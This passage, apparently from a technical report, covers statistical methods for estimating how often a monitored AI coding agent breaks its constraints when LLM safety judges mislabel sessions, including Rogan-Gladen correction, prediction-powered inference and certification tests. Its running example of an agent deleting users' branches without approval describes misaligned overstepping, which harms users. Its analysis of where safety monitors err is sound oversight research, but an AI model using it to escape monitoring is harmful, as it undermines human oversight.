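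Kappa also combines misses and false flags into one number. At a 1% violation rate, a judge that catches only half of all violations but has an FPR of 0.67% has the same kappa as Judge A, 0.46. An operator who wanted to block dangerous commands would choose Judge A, while an operator with few people to check flags might choose the other judge. Neither operator could make that choice from kappa or use kappa to correct a flag rate. Readers can calculate all of these measures if an evaluation publishes the four counts, but not if it publishes only kappa.

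### How much a judge's errors vary

A calibration set measures the judge's error rates on one kind of traffic with one prompt. The published audits suggest these rates can change a lot when either the traffic or the prompt changes.

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, studied whether office assistants become less safe as they store notes from earlier tasks. They ran the assistants on the same requests with and without the stored notes, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge the responses. A human annotator then labelled 855 pairs:

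| | Violations the judge caught | TPR | Safe responses it flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 79 of 83 | 95.2% | 35 of 772 | 4.5% |
| With memory | 175 of 177 | 98.9% | 112 of 678 | 16.5% |

The intervals for the two FPRs, 3.3% to 6.2% and 13.9% to 19.5%, are far apart. The annotator found 94 more violations with memory than without it, so memory did make the assistants less safe. But the judge's flags rose by 173, so nearly half of that increase came from the judge's errors. The FPR also differed greatly between settings. The published precision and recall imply that the judge flagged about 29% of safe responses from a simulated university registrar's office when the assistant had memory, but about 1% for a mailbox from the energy company Enron.

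Al-Tawaha and colleagues sorted 159 disagreements by cause. In 78 the judge treated ordinary office work as a violation, and in 31 it cited information that wasn't in the response. In one case it reported that an assistant had revealed something about a patient whom the response never mentioned. They argue that errors like these don't depend on how much the assistant has stored, so they can't explain why violations increase as memory grows. That may be right, but they infer it from the kinds of error. In another 26 disagreements, the assistant gave a user that user's own data and the judge mistook it for somebody else's. More stored data could plausibly make this mistake more common. Measuring the FPR at each amount of memory would show whether the judge's errors contribute to the increase.

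The 43 false positives in Lin and colleagues' audit also had a common cause. In each, the model refused and then discussed the subject harmlessly, for example by explaining why the request was dangerous. The judge's FPR therefore depends on how often a model refuses this way. If a developer trained a model to explain its refusals, the flag rate would rise even though the model behaved just as safely. Lin and colleagues conclude that the judge only overestimates risk. That is true of their sample apart from the three misses, but it is a poor assumption for a new sample.

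*A Coin Flip for Safety* varied the model and the attack. It tested four other judges on 2,746 of its outputs, half of which people had labelled harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On outputs from plain harmful requests, the accuracy of a judge called HarmBench fell to 45% for one model and was 58% for another. Another judge's score for ranking harmful outputs above harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. The paper concludes that judges do only slightly better than a coin flip, but StrongREJECT had already removed the easy cases, mostly plain refusals, from this set. Accuracy would be much higher on an ordinary mix of outputs. The variation between models and attacks is more useful to an operator, who should not assume that Judge A's error rates will stay the same after a change of agent.

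The judge's instructions are another source of variation. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) rewrote a safety policy without changing its meaning, for instance by moving an exception from the middle of a rule to the top of the document. Three annotators certified that each rewrite required and permitted the same things as the original. The judges then labelled the same agent sessions under both versions. Because a judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt, Weng and colleagues also ran each original prompt three times and subtracted the rate at which those verdicts differed.

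Rewording the policy without changing its meaning flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond that baseline. Making the policy more lenient flipped between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost all in the expected direction, so the judges were not ignoring the policy. The four judges in the main test were small, inexpensive models. A larger one, GPT-5.6 Sol, had no flips beyond the baseline when the policy was reworded with the same meaning.

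The 9.1% overstates the danger for routine monitoring because half of the sessions from one of the two benchmarks were ambiguous by design, compared with about 10% of the whole benchmark, and because flips in opposite directions partly cancel out in a flag rate. But a rise in Judge A's FPR from 2% to 2.44% was enough to make the violation rate appear to double, so operators should remeasure the TPR and FPR after any edit to the judge's prompt, even one that only tidies it.

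### Estimating errors without reference labels

Reference labels are expensive, but an operator may already have labels from three judges for every session. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating each labeller's error rates only from how the labellers agree and disagree. Their example was doctors' assessments of patients.

The model assumes that each session has an unobserved true label. A session contains a violation with probability *v*. Labeller *j* flags a session with probability TPRⱼ if it contains a violation and FPRⱼ if it does not. Crucially, the model also assumes that labellers err independently once the true label is fixed. If one labeller wrongly flags a compliant session, the others are no more likely to flag it than any other compliant session.

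The computer then estimates everything by repetition:

1. Give each session a starting probability of being a violation, such as the share of labellers that flagged it.
2. Treat these probabilities as fractional labels. The average over all sessions is the estimate of *v*. For each labeller, the TPR is the sum of the probabilities over the sessions it flagged, divided by their sum over all sessions. The FPR is the same calculation with one minus each probability.
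3. Use the new *v*, TPRs and FPRs to recalculate each session's probability by Bayes' rule.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

As an example of step 3, take three judges with Judge A's error rates, a violation rate of 1%, and a session that exactly two of them flagged. The probability that a session is a violation and receives this pattern of flags is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.00081. The probability that it is compliant and receives the same pattern is 0.99 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.00039. The probability that the flagged session is a violation is therefore 0.00081/(0.00081 + 0.00039), or about 68%. It would be 99.9% if all three judges had flagged the session and 0.5% if only one had.

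The operator needs at least three labellers to estimate the model's unknowns. Three labellers can produce eight patterns of flags, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers, and the model has seven unknowns: three TPRs, three FPRs and *v*. Two labellers give only three numbers for five unknowns. The operator must also assume that the labellers do better than chance, because the model fits the data equally well if "violation" and "compliant" are swapped. With exactly three labellers, there are no spare numbers to test the independence assumption. A fourth labeller brings the total to fifteen numbers for nine unknowns, so a poor fit can at least be a warning that the assumption may be wrong.

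If the labellers share errors, the method can go badly wrong while appearing to work well. Let each of the three judges have a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.02, exactly like Judge A, with independent misses. But let all three make their false flags on the same 198 compliant sessions, perhaps because users there gave approval in an unusual way. In 10,000 sessions with 100 real violations, about 271 will have flags from all three judges: 73 violations and the 198 shared mistakes. Sessions with one or two flags will be rare. The Dawid-Skene model can explain this only by supposing that violations are common and the judges excellent:

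| | Truth | Dawid-Skene estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 1% | about 3% |
| TPR of each judge | 90% | 97% |
| FPR of each judge | 2% | below 0.01% |

More sessions would not help, because the estimates would converge on the wrong values. Shared misses have the opposite effect. When every judge misses a violation, the session gets the same labels as a compliant one, so the model overestimates the TPRs and underestimates the violation rate.

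Language-model judges probably share errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that the judges were almost unanimous, and usually wrong, on some kinds of request. It also tested judges on the outputs where every other judge disagreed with people. Three judges that were right in 51% to 59% of all cases were right in only 17% to 30% of these. Berlin and Swanda chose judges from different companies because related models share biases, which is sensible but doesn't guarantee independence. Running one judge three times is worse, because the three sets of labels will repeat most of the same mistakes.

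The method's estimates are more believable when the labellers work differently, such as a fixed rule, a language model and a person. Even then, the operator should check the estimates against a small calibration set. If the estimated false positive rate is 0.01% but reviewers reject two thirds of the flags they read, the independence assumption has failed.

### When the reviewers disagree

The analysis so far assumes that the reference labels are correct, but reviewers make mistakes too, and those mistakes distort the results more when violations are rare. Suppose reviewers catch every violation but also wrongly mark 0.5% of compliant sessions as violations, independently of Judge A. In 10,000 sessions with 100 real violations, they will record about 150. Judge A flags 90 of the real ones and about one of the other 50, so its measured TPR is 61% instead of 90%. A second reading of every session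 marked as a violation removes most of this error and takes little extra work, because so few sessions are marked. If the reviewers and the judge make the same mistakes, the judge instead looks better than it is.

Recent safety labelling suggests that an error rate of 0.5% would be very good. The researchers behind *A Coin Flip for Safety* checked 90 labels from hired annotators, who had passed a ten-question quiz, and agreed with 95% of them on whether the output was harmful. In Berlin and Swanda's study, three people and three language models labelled the same 392 conversations from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests (the judge of that name comes from the same project). All six used the same detailed definitions. The table gives the number of conversations per 1,000 on which each group of three was not unanimous:

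| Category | Three people | Three language models |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |

Berlin and Swanda regard most of the human disagreement as error. Their definition of harassment runs to over 300 lines, more than an annotator can keep in mind, so annotators fall back on intuition. They examined 91 cases in which the majority of people disagreed with the majority of models, and found that annotators had often chosen a neighbouring category without checking the definition. Annotators had also flagged death threats with no identifiable target, which the definition excludes. In Berlin and Swanda's view, the definition fixes a correct label for each session, so the remedy is either better training or a labeller that applies the whole definition every time. They favour the second, with a language model as the labeller. Their figures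 support the models' consistency more strongly than their correctness, since three models can agree because they share a mistake. Cisco also sells products that depend on this kind of labelling.

People may also disagree because the constraint does not settle the case. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) separates misunderstandings of the task from ambiguous wording and real differences in values. The study used a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations with a chatbot, and fitted a short set of rules to predict each person's labels. The rules showed that some raters had mistakenly marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the task was to rate the chatbot's reply. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. The experts' labels counted those replies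 as safe, but the instructions did not say whether changing the subject was good enough, so the raters had a reasonable case.

The two views lead to different reference labels. If the disagreement is error, a senior reviewer can decide each case, and a majority vote is a tolerable substitute. If the wording is ambiguous, a vote hides the problem because the result depends on who votes. The operator should instead rule on the case, add the ruling to the definition and relabel similar sessions. Where values differ, Oesterling and colleagues call for deliberation about whose view the policy should reflect. They also admit that ambiguity and values are hard to separate, since any clarification favours somebody's view. To tell error from ambiguity, the operator can return the session to both reviewers with the relevant rule marked. If they now agree, one of them had made a mistake. The rule needs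 clarifying if each reviewer defends a different reading.

The ambiguous request for the coding agent to "clean up old branches" is one such case. Suppose 40 of the week's 100 violations are deletions on the shared server after such a request, and Judge A flags 36 of them. If the request does not count as approval, the violation rate is 1% and Judge A's FPR is 2%. If it does count, the violation rate is 0.6%, and the 36 flags become false positives that raise the FPR to 2.4%. The agent and the judge are the same in both cases, but depending on what counts as approval, the violation rate is either the 1% that the monitor must catch or barely above the tolerated rate.

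Until the operator has decided what counts as approval, it is more honest to keep both a strict and a lenient label for each session and calculate every figure with each. ASSEBench, one of the benchmarks that Weng and colleagues used, includes both labels from humans for 1,476 agent sessions, and the two differ in about 10% of them.

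## Estimating the true violation rate from noisy labels

An operator who knows Judge A's TPR and FPR can work back from the flag rate to the violation rate. With its terms rearranged, the formula for the flag rate is

flag rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *v*.

For Judge A, each percentage point of violations adds 0.88 points of flags to the 2% that a fully compliant agent would get. Solving for *v* gives

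*v* = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

With 288 flags in 10,000 sessions, the estimate is (0.0288 − 0.02)/0.88 = 0.01, or 1%, which is the true rate in the running example. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and it is now called the Rogan-Gladen estimator. The estimator works only if the judge flags violating sessions more often than compliant ones.

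*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same correction for language-model judges. In the paper's simulations, 95% intervals built from the judge's raw labels almost never contained the true rate, while intervals built from the corrected estimate contained it close to 95% of the time. However, the corrected intervals can be very wide, and they usually are when violations are rare.

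### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Suppose the operator estimated Judge A's TPR on 100 violating sessions and its FPR on 1,000 compliant ones. The estimate of *v* then has three inputs, each with its own sampling error. An error in the flag rate changes the estimate by 1/(TPR − FPR) times as much. An error in the FPR changes it by (1 − *v*)/(TPR − FPR) times as much, in the opposite direction, and an error in the TPR by only *v*/(TPR − FPR) times as much. Squaring each multiplier, multiplying it by the variance of its input and adding the results gives

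variance ≈ [*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *v*)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + *v*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁] / (TPR − FPR)².

Here *f* is the flag rate among *n* judged sessions, *m*₀ is the number of compliant sessions in the calibration set and *m*₁ is the number of violating ones. The three terms contribute very unequally:

| Source of error | Standard error from this source alone | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
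| Flag rate, from 10,000 sessions | 0.19 points | 13% |
| FPR, from 1,000 compliant sessions | 0.50 points | 87% |
| TPR, from 100 violating sessions | 0.03 points | under 1% |
| All three together | 0.53 points | 100% |

A standard error of 0.53 percentage points around an estimate of 1% gives a 95% interval from about 0% to 2%. The agent's true violation rate could therefore be well below the tolerated 0.5%, or twice the rate that the monitor must catch.

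The estimate is sensitive to the FPR because the FPR applies to the 99% of sessions that are compliant. Judge A wrongly flagged 20 of the 1,000 compliant sessions, but it could by chance have flagged 25. The same 288 flags would then imply a violation rate of 0.43% instead of 1%. If the TPR were 80% instead of 90%, they would imply 1.13%, so a 10-point error in the TPR would change the estimate much less than a half-point error in the FPR. Running the judge on more sessions would barely reduce the standard error, which would still be 0.50 percentage points with a million sessions.

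Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of human labels between compliant and violating sessions. For Judge A, the rule gives about 15 compliant sessions for every violating one, which is close to the ten to one used here and leaves the standard error at 0.53 points. An equal split would raise it to 0.70. Finding 100 violating sessions is probably the most laborious part of building this calibration set, but it barely improves the estimate. A plain random sample of 1,100 sessions, with about 11 violations, would give a standard error of 0.52.

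The operator can also get an interval by simulation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different peer reviews were similar. To estimate the uncertainty in the corrected share of similar pairs, the study randomly redrew the set of papers 10,000 times, each time also redrawing the TPR and FPR and applying the Rogan-Gladen formula. It redrew whole papers because pairs from the same paper are not independent. An operator whose users each have many similar sessions could redraw users for the same reason.

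### Negative estimates

The formula gives a negative violation rate whenever the flag rate is below the measured FPR. If Judge A flagged only 180 of the 10,000 sessions, the estimate would be −0.23%. This needn't mean that anything has gone wrong, because a calibration set of this size produces a negative estimate about one time in six when the true violation rate is 0.5%.

When the corrected share is negative, the usual remedy is to report zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does. The judge in that study wrongly matched about 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so any raw share below 3.2% becomes a corrected share of zero. But 3 out of 94 is compatible with a false positive rate from 1.1% to 9.0%, so the 3.2% cut-off is only a rough estimate.

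A reported zero should come with an upper limit. For 180 flags the limit is about 0.8%, so the agent may well be above its tolerated rate. The operator should also keep a record of the negative estimate. If the operator replaces every negative estimate with zero, an average over several weeks will be too high, because the replacement shrinks only the downward errors.

A flag rate far below the FPR is more worrying. Even a perfect agent should get about 200 flags in 10,000 sessions, and a count of 100 would be more than two standard errors below that. A change in the judge or the traffic since calibration is a likelier explanation than chance. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of transaction agents in production, the judge flagged nothing in one batch. No formula can recover a violation rate from a batch with no flags.

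Where that judge did raise flags, a flag rate of 10% implied a true rate between 29% and 56%, because the judge had caught so few defects in testing. *Catching One in Five* presents this range only as an order of magnitude, partly because it measured the judge's TPR per defect pattern but the flag rate per conversation turn. Judge A's operator would make the same mistake by combining a TPR measured on single commands with a flag rate measured on whole sessions.

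### When human labels alone do better

Reviewers who read 1,100 random sessions could also estimate the violation rate by counting the violations, without the judge. The standard error would be √(0.01 × 0.99/1,100), or 0.30 percentage points, compared with 0.53 for the Rogan-Gladen estimate. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is less precise even though it uses about the same number of human labels and 10,000 extra labels from the judge.

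Lee and colleagues work out when this happens. They compare two uses of the same human labels: measuring the judge's errors, or estimating the rate directly. Even if the judge can label unlimited sessions for free, the corrected estimate is more precise only if

*v*(1 − *v*) ≥ [(1 − *v*) × FPR(1 − FPR) + *v* × TPR(1 − TPR)] / (TPR − FPR)².

This version assumes a large random calibration set. Judge A fails the test at a violation rate of 1%. It would pass if its FPR fell from 2% to about 0.7%, or if violations rose to about 2.9% of sessions. A judge that correctly classified 90% of violating sessions and 90% of compliant sessions would pass only at violation rates between 17% and 83%. At a rate of 1%, a judge equally accurate on both kinds of session would have to be right just over 99% of the time to pass.

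Real judges can fail even when conditions are favourable. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two models' answers. Conditions there are favourable because the rate being estimated is how often one model wins, which tends to be much closer to 50% than a violation rate is. None of the seven passed, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini did pass on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so whether a judge passes depends on the task as well as the judge.

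### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen estimator uses human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. If the labelled sessions are a random sample, the share that humans marked as violations is also direct evidence about the violation rate. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses that evidence too.

The operator takes the judge's flag rate on the large set of sessions and subtracts the amount by which the judge overcounts on the human-labelled sample:

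estimate = flag rate on the large set − (flag rate on the sample − violation rate on the sample).

As long as the sample is random, the estimate is correct on average whatever mistakes the judge makes, so the operator does not need to estimate a TPR or an FPR.

Suppose the true violation rate is 1% and Judge A flags 288 of 10,000 sessions, or 2.88%. Reviewers read a separate random sample of 1,100 sessions and find 11 violations, or 1.00%. By chance, Judge A flags 38 sessions in that sample, or 3.45%, about six more than expected from its 2.88% rate. The corrected estimate is 2.88% − (3.45% − 1.00%) = 0.43%. The reviewers' count alone matches the true rate, but the correction moves the estimate below the tolerated rate.

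The same formula can be rearranged, with a weight λ in front of the judge's contribution:

estimate = violation rate on the sample + λ × (flag rate on the large set − flag rate on the sample).

The term in brackets shows whether the sample has an unusual number of flags. If it does, it probably has an unusual number of violations too, and the reviewers' count needs adjusting. Plain PPI uses a weight of 1, so it treats each extra flag as an extra violation. But only about 31% of Judge A's flags are real violations, and about 0.1% of its unflagged sessions are, so each extra flag means about 0.31 extra violations on average. The best weight is slightly lower, 0.28, because the flag rate on the 10,000 sessions is also slightly uncertain.

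The version with a tuned weight is called PPI++. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the Rogan-Gladen estimator also fits this formula, with a weight of 1/(TPR − FPR). All four ways of using the 1,100 human labels therefore differ only in how much they rely on the judge:

| Method | Weight | Estimate in the example | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
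| Human labels alone | 0 | 1.00% | 0.30 points |
| Tuned PPI | 0.28 | 0.84% | 0.26 points |
| Plain PPI | 1 | 0.43% | 0.46 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.14 | 0.35% | 0.52 points |

The standard errors for the two kinds of PPI come from formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Plain PPI would have a standard error of 0.43 points even if Judge A labelled an unlimited number of sessions. For Judge A, any weight above about 0.56 is worse than ignoring the judge. As a rough rule, plain PPI improves on human labels alone only if more than half of the judge's flags are correct.

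Even the tuned weight improves precision only slightly. Reviewers working alone would need to read about 1,460 sessions to reach the same standard error of 0.26 points, so Judge A's 10,000 labels save them from reading about 360. Having Judge A label more sessions would help little, because the standard error never falls below 0.256 points. An operator who wants a more precise estimate should find a judge with fewer false positives or pay for more human labels.

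Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples tuned PPI is at least as precise as any other standard way of combining the two kinds of label, and that Rogan-Gladen is always less precise than plain PPI unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, using 10% of each set of 414 to 494 votes for calibration. Every corrected method's 90% intervals contained the true win rate about 90% of the time or more. Tuned PPI's intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average, plain PPI's 35 to 44, and Rogan-Gladen's 76 to 96.

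Rogan-Gladen sometimes does better. Lee and colleagues got 95% intervals 18 to 27 points wide from a different set of Chatbot Arena votes. Chen and colleagues tested weak judges, and a Rogan-Gladen interval widens quickly as the gap between TPR and FPR closes. PPI works better with a poor judge because the tuned weight on the judge's labels shrinks towards zero, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels.

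Neither comparison covers violation rates near 1%. Chen and colleagues simulated rates from 10% to 90%, with judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time. Their formulas still apply to rarer violations, but are approximate when the sample contains only 11 violations. A normal interval can extend below zero, so Chen and colleagues calculate theirs on the log-odds scale, which keeps both ends between 0% and 100%. For an estimate of 1% with a standard error of 0.26 percentage points, this gives a 95% interval of 0.60% to 1.66%. That interval would just exclude the tolerated rate, but a slightly unlucky sample could give an estimate of 0.84%, and the interval around that estimate would include it.

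### Putting limits on the judge's errors

Maximum likelihood is another way to combine the labels. It looks for the values of *v*, TPR and FPR that make the observed labels most probable. A session with both kinds of label falls into one of four groups:

| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | *v* × TPR | *v* × (1 − TPR) |
| Compliant | (1 − *v*) × FPR | (1 − *v*) × (1 − FPR) |

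A session with only the judge's label is flagged with probability FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *v*. The computer finds the values of TPR, FPR and *v* that maximise the product of the probabilities of all the observed sessions. According to Chen and colleagues, this method is exactly as precise as tuned PPI with large samples, so on its own it offers no improvement.

Spelling out the judge's error rates lets the operator restrict them. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) call this constrained maximum likelihood in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. The search considers only TPRs and FPRs within set bounds, which prevents a small, unlucky sample from producing implausible error rates that lead to a bad estimate of *v*.

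Good bounds on the error rates can make the estimate much more precise. If Judge A's operator knew both error rates exactly, the standard error would fall from 0.26 to 0.16 percentage points, as if reviewers had read about 3,800 sessions instead of 1,100. Bounds that exclude the true values bias the estimate, and more data will not remove that bias. Shen and colleagues show that when failures are rare, the bias comes mostly from errors in the FPR. At a violation rate of 1%, an error in the assumed FPR biases the estimate 99 times as much as an equal error in the assumed TPR. If the operator fixed the FPR at 2% when it was really 2.44%, the estimate would be about a third of a percentage point too high.

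For Judge A, fixing the FPR improves on tuned PPI only if the assumed value is within about a quarter of a point of the truth. The 1,100 human labels are too few to establish this, since they give an FPR estimate with a standard error of 0.42 points. The operator would need outside evidence, such as a much larger audit of the same judge on similar sessions. An audit of about 20,000 compliant sessions would reduce the standard error to 0.1 points.

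In their experiments, Shen and colleagues took the bounds from the human-labelled sample itself rather than from outside evidence, as ranges with a 75% probability of containing the true TPR and FPR. On sets of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance between estimate and truth) by up to about 9% compared with tuned PPI and similar methods, which is roughly the reduction that 10% more human labels would give. The error fell by up to about 30% when they divided the examples into three groups by a confidence score, calculated from the judge's logits (the raw scores behind its choice of words), and estimated each group separately.

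The bounds come from labels that the likelihood already includes, so it is a little surprising that they help. Shen and colleagues say that this reuse works well in their experiments but that their theory does not cover it. They also warn that the method can perform poorly when the human-labelled sample contains few examples of the rarer class. Their simulated failure rates were between 40% and 60%, so an operator with 11 violations in the sample shouldn't count on gains of this size. Splitting the 11 among three groups would leave some groups with almost none. Constrained maximum likelihood seems most useful when human labels are few and there is good independent evidence about the FPR.

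### When the calibration set is out of date

All of these estimators assume that the human-labelled sessions represent the traffic being monitored, but they rely on different aspects of the match. Suppose reviewers labelled 1,100 random sessions in a month when the violation rate was 0.5%. The rate has since doubled to 1%, while Judge A's TPR and FPR have not changed. On average, the flag rate has risen from 2.44% to 2.88%, and the estimates are:

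| Method | Weight | Average estimate (true rate 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old human labels alone | 0 | 0.50% |
| Tuned PPI | 0.17 | 0.57% |
| Plain PPI | 1 | 0.94% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.14 | 1.00% |

The methods that are most precise with a fresh sample do worst when the sample is old. Tuned PPI relies mainly on the reviewers' count, which describes the agent's past behaviour. It gives the automated labels even less weight than it would with a fresh sample, because violations were rarer when the reviewers labelled the old one. It would therefore miss most of a rise in violations, which the monitor is meant to detect.

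Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because the TPR and FPR describe how the judge labels violating and compliant sessions, so they need not change when violations become more common. Chen and colleagues prefer tuned PPI because they assume that the human-labelled sessions are a random sample of the sessions under study. Each recommendation is sound under its own assumptions. An operator who can get fresh labels should use tuned PPI, and one with only an old calibration set should use Rogan-Gladen and accept the wide interval.

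Rogan-Gladen can mislead when the judge's error rates change, as they often do. In the audit of office assistants by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, the judge's FPR was much higher when the assistants had memory. The violation rate rose by 11.0 percentage points with memory, while the judge's raw flag rate rose by 20.2 points. Correcting both flag rates with the error rates measured without memory would have given an estimated increase of 22.3 points, which is even further from the true increase.

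In general, if the operator applies one version's error rates to another version of the agent, the estimate is wrong by

[*v* × (change in TPR) + (1 − *v*) × (change in FPR)] / (old TPR − old FPR).

Fiedler derives the equivalent formula for a judge that grades answers as right or wrong, and tests what happens when two models share one calibration. The test used questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark and two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology, Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave very different answers:

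| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned PPI, calibrated on each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and using one calibration for both models more than doubled the error. When judging Qwen's answers, Mistral Large was 38 percentage points more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, but the difference was only 9 points for Gemma's answers. Calibrating separately for each model no longer produced the wrong ranking with high confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

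Tuned PPI was the only method to get the direction right, though its interval also excluded the true value. Fiedler attributes this error to the quality of the judge, but an unlucky calibration sample could explain it equally well. The study used one random split of the questions, and a second judge produced almost the same overestimate, as one would expect if the estimate depended mainly on the human labels.

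Fiedler proposes checking TPR − FPR for each model before trusting a correction, and checking that it is similar for both models before sharing a calibration. These checks are sensible but not sufficient. On the mathematics questions, the difference between the two models' TPR − FPR was small enough to be chance, but the shared calibration still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were almost level. When violations are rare, a corrected estimate can also be imprecise despite a high TPR − FPR. Judge A's TPR − FPR is 0.88, better than any judge's in Fiedler's study, but its corrected estimate is still less precise than human labels alone. The operator should therefore compare the FPR with the violation rate as well.

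It is safest for reviewers to label a new random sample of current traffic each time the operator estimates the rate. PPI then stays unbiased even if the violation rate and the judge's errors change between periods. A monitor that runs for months therefore needs a steady supply of new human labels. If the sample deliberately over-represents flagged sessions, the operator needs to weight each session, as when measuring the TPR.

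Reviewers' mistakes remain in all of these estimates, because every method, including Lee and colleagues', treats the human label as the truth.

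## Trading detection of real failures against tolerance of label noise

The operator needs a default for when the estimated violation rate is too uncertain to settle a decision. Suppose a new version of the coding agent is ready for release, and its estimated violation rate is 0.4%, with an interval wide enough to include rates above the tolerated 0.5%. The operator could release it because the data don't show that it exceeds the limit, or hold it back because they don't show that it meets the limit. When labels are noisy, releasing by default may expose users to a version with too many violations, while holding back by default may make the operator delay an acceptable one.

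### Certifying and alarming

A certifying test assumes that the violation rate is too high until the data make that implausible. An alarming test assumes that the rate is acceptable until the data make that implausible. Suppose reviewers label 1,000 random sessions perfectly, and each test may wrongly abandon its assumption at most 5% of the time when the true rate is 0.5%:

| Violations found | Certifying test | Alarming test |
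|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Certificate | No alarm |
| 2 to 9 | No certificate | No alarm |
| 10 or more | No certificate | Alarm |

An agent that breaks its constraints in 1% of sessions would fail to set off the alarm 46% of the time, but would get a certificate only about once in 2,000 attempts. An agent that breaks them in 0.1% of sessions would almost never set off the alarm, but would fail to get a certificate 26% of the time.

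A wrong certificate or a missed alarm harms users, because the agent goes on deleting their branches. A false alarm makes the operator investigate needlessly, and a wrongly refused certificate delays the release or requires more labelling. A test for certifying the agent limits the chance of a wrong certificate to 5%, which protects users, while a test for raising an alarm limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, which protects the operator. In either test, the operator can limit the opposite error only by collecting enough data.

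Noisier labels widen the range in the middle row of the table, which hurts the operator if the test is a certifying one and the users if it is an alarming one. It seems sensible to certify before a release or a change of model, when waiting does little harm, and to rely on alarms afterwards. These error rates apply only when the data are tested once, so an operator who tests every week needs other methods.

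### The "Noisy but Valid" test

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give a certifying test for labels from an imperfect judge. It has three steps:

1. Estimate the judge's TPR and FPR on a human-labelled calibration set, and translate the tolerated rate *v*₀ into a flag rate: *f*₀ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *v*₀.
2. Subtract a margin for chance, both in the flag count and in the estimates of TPR and FPR.
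3. Certify the agent if its flag rate is below the result.

With *n* judged sessions and a calibration set of *m*₁ violating and *m*₀ compliant sessions, the cut-off is

*f*₀ − 1.645 × √[*f*₀(1 − *f*₀)/*n* + *v*₀² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁ + (1 − *v*₀)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀].

The 1.645 is the normal-distribution value for a 5% chance of a wrong certificate. The terms under the square root represent the same three sources of error as in the Rogan-Gladen estimate, calculated at the tolerated rate.

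For Judge A and a tolerated rate of 0.5%, *f*₀ is 2.44%. With 10,000 judged sessions, 100 violating calibration sessions and 1,000 compliant ones, the margin is 0.77 percentage points, so the agent passes if its flag rate is below 1.67%, or at most 167 flags. But Judge A flags about 200 of 10,000 sessions even if the agent never breaks the constraint. Such an agent would get a certificate only about one time in five, mostly when the calibration set happened to overstate Judge A's FPR.

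Feng and colleagues compare their test with an "oracle" that knows the judge's TPR and FPR exactly. They prove that the oracle is always more powerful when the judge labels many sessions, and they call the difference in power the oracle gap. The gap is very large here. An oracle would certify the flawless agent about 91% of the time from the same 10,000 labels. Increasing the number of compliant sessions in the calibration set from 1,000 to 20,000 would raise the real test's chance of certifying the agent to about 79%.

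Bounds on the TPR and FPR also increased the test's power in their experiments, most of all with fewer than 50 calibration examples. But if the bounds exclude the true values, the test can issue too many wrong certificates.

### When human labels are enough

The operator could also ignore the judge and certify from the human labels alone. Feng and colleagues show that, with large samples, the judge's labels give a more powerful test if

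(TPR − FPR)² > [*v*₀² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*v* + (1 − *v*₀)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − *v*)] / [*v*(1 − *v*)],

where *v* is the true violation rate. When *v* equals *v*₀, this is the same as the condition that Lee and colleagues derived for estimating a rate.

Judge A would be a good choice in the range of rates that Feng and colleagues mostly study. For a tolerated rate of 25% and a true rate of 15%, the left side is 0.77 and the right side is 0.40. For a tolerated rate of 0.5% and a true rate of 0.1%, the left side is still 0.77, but the right side is about 22. Reviewers who read 1,100 random sessions from that agent could certify it about 70% of the time, while the test with Judge A would do so less than 20% of the time.

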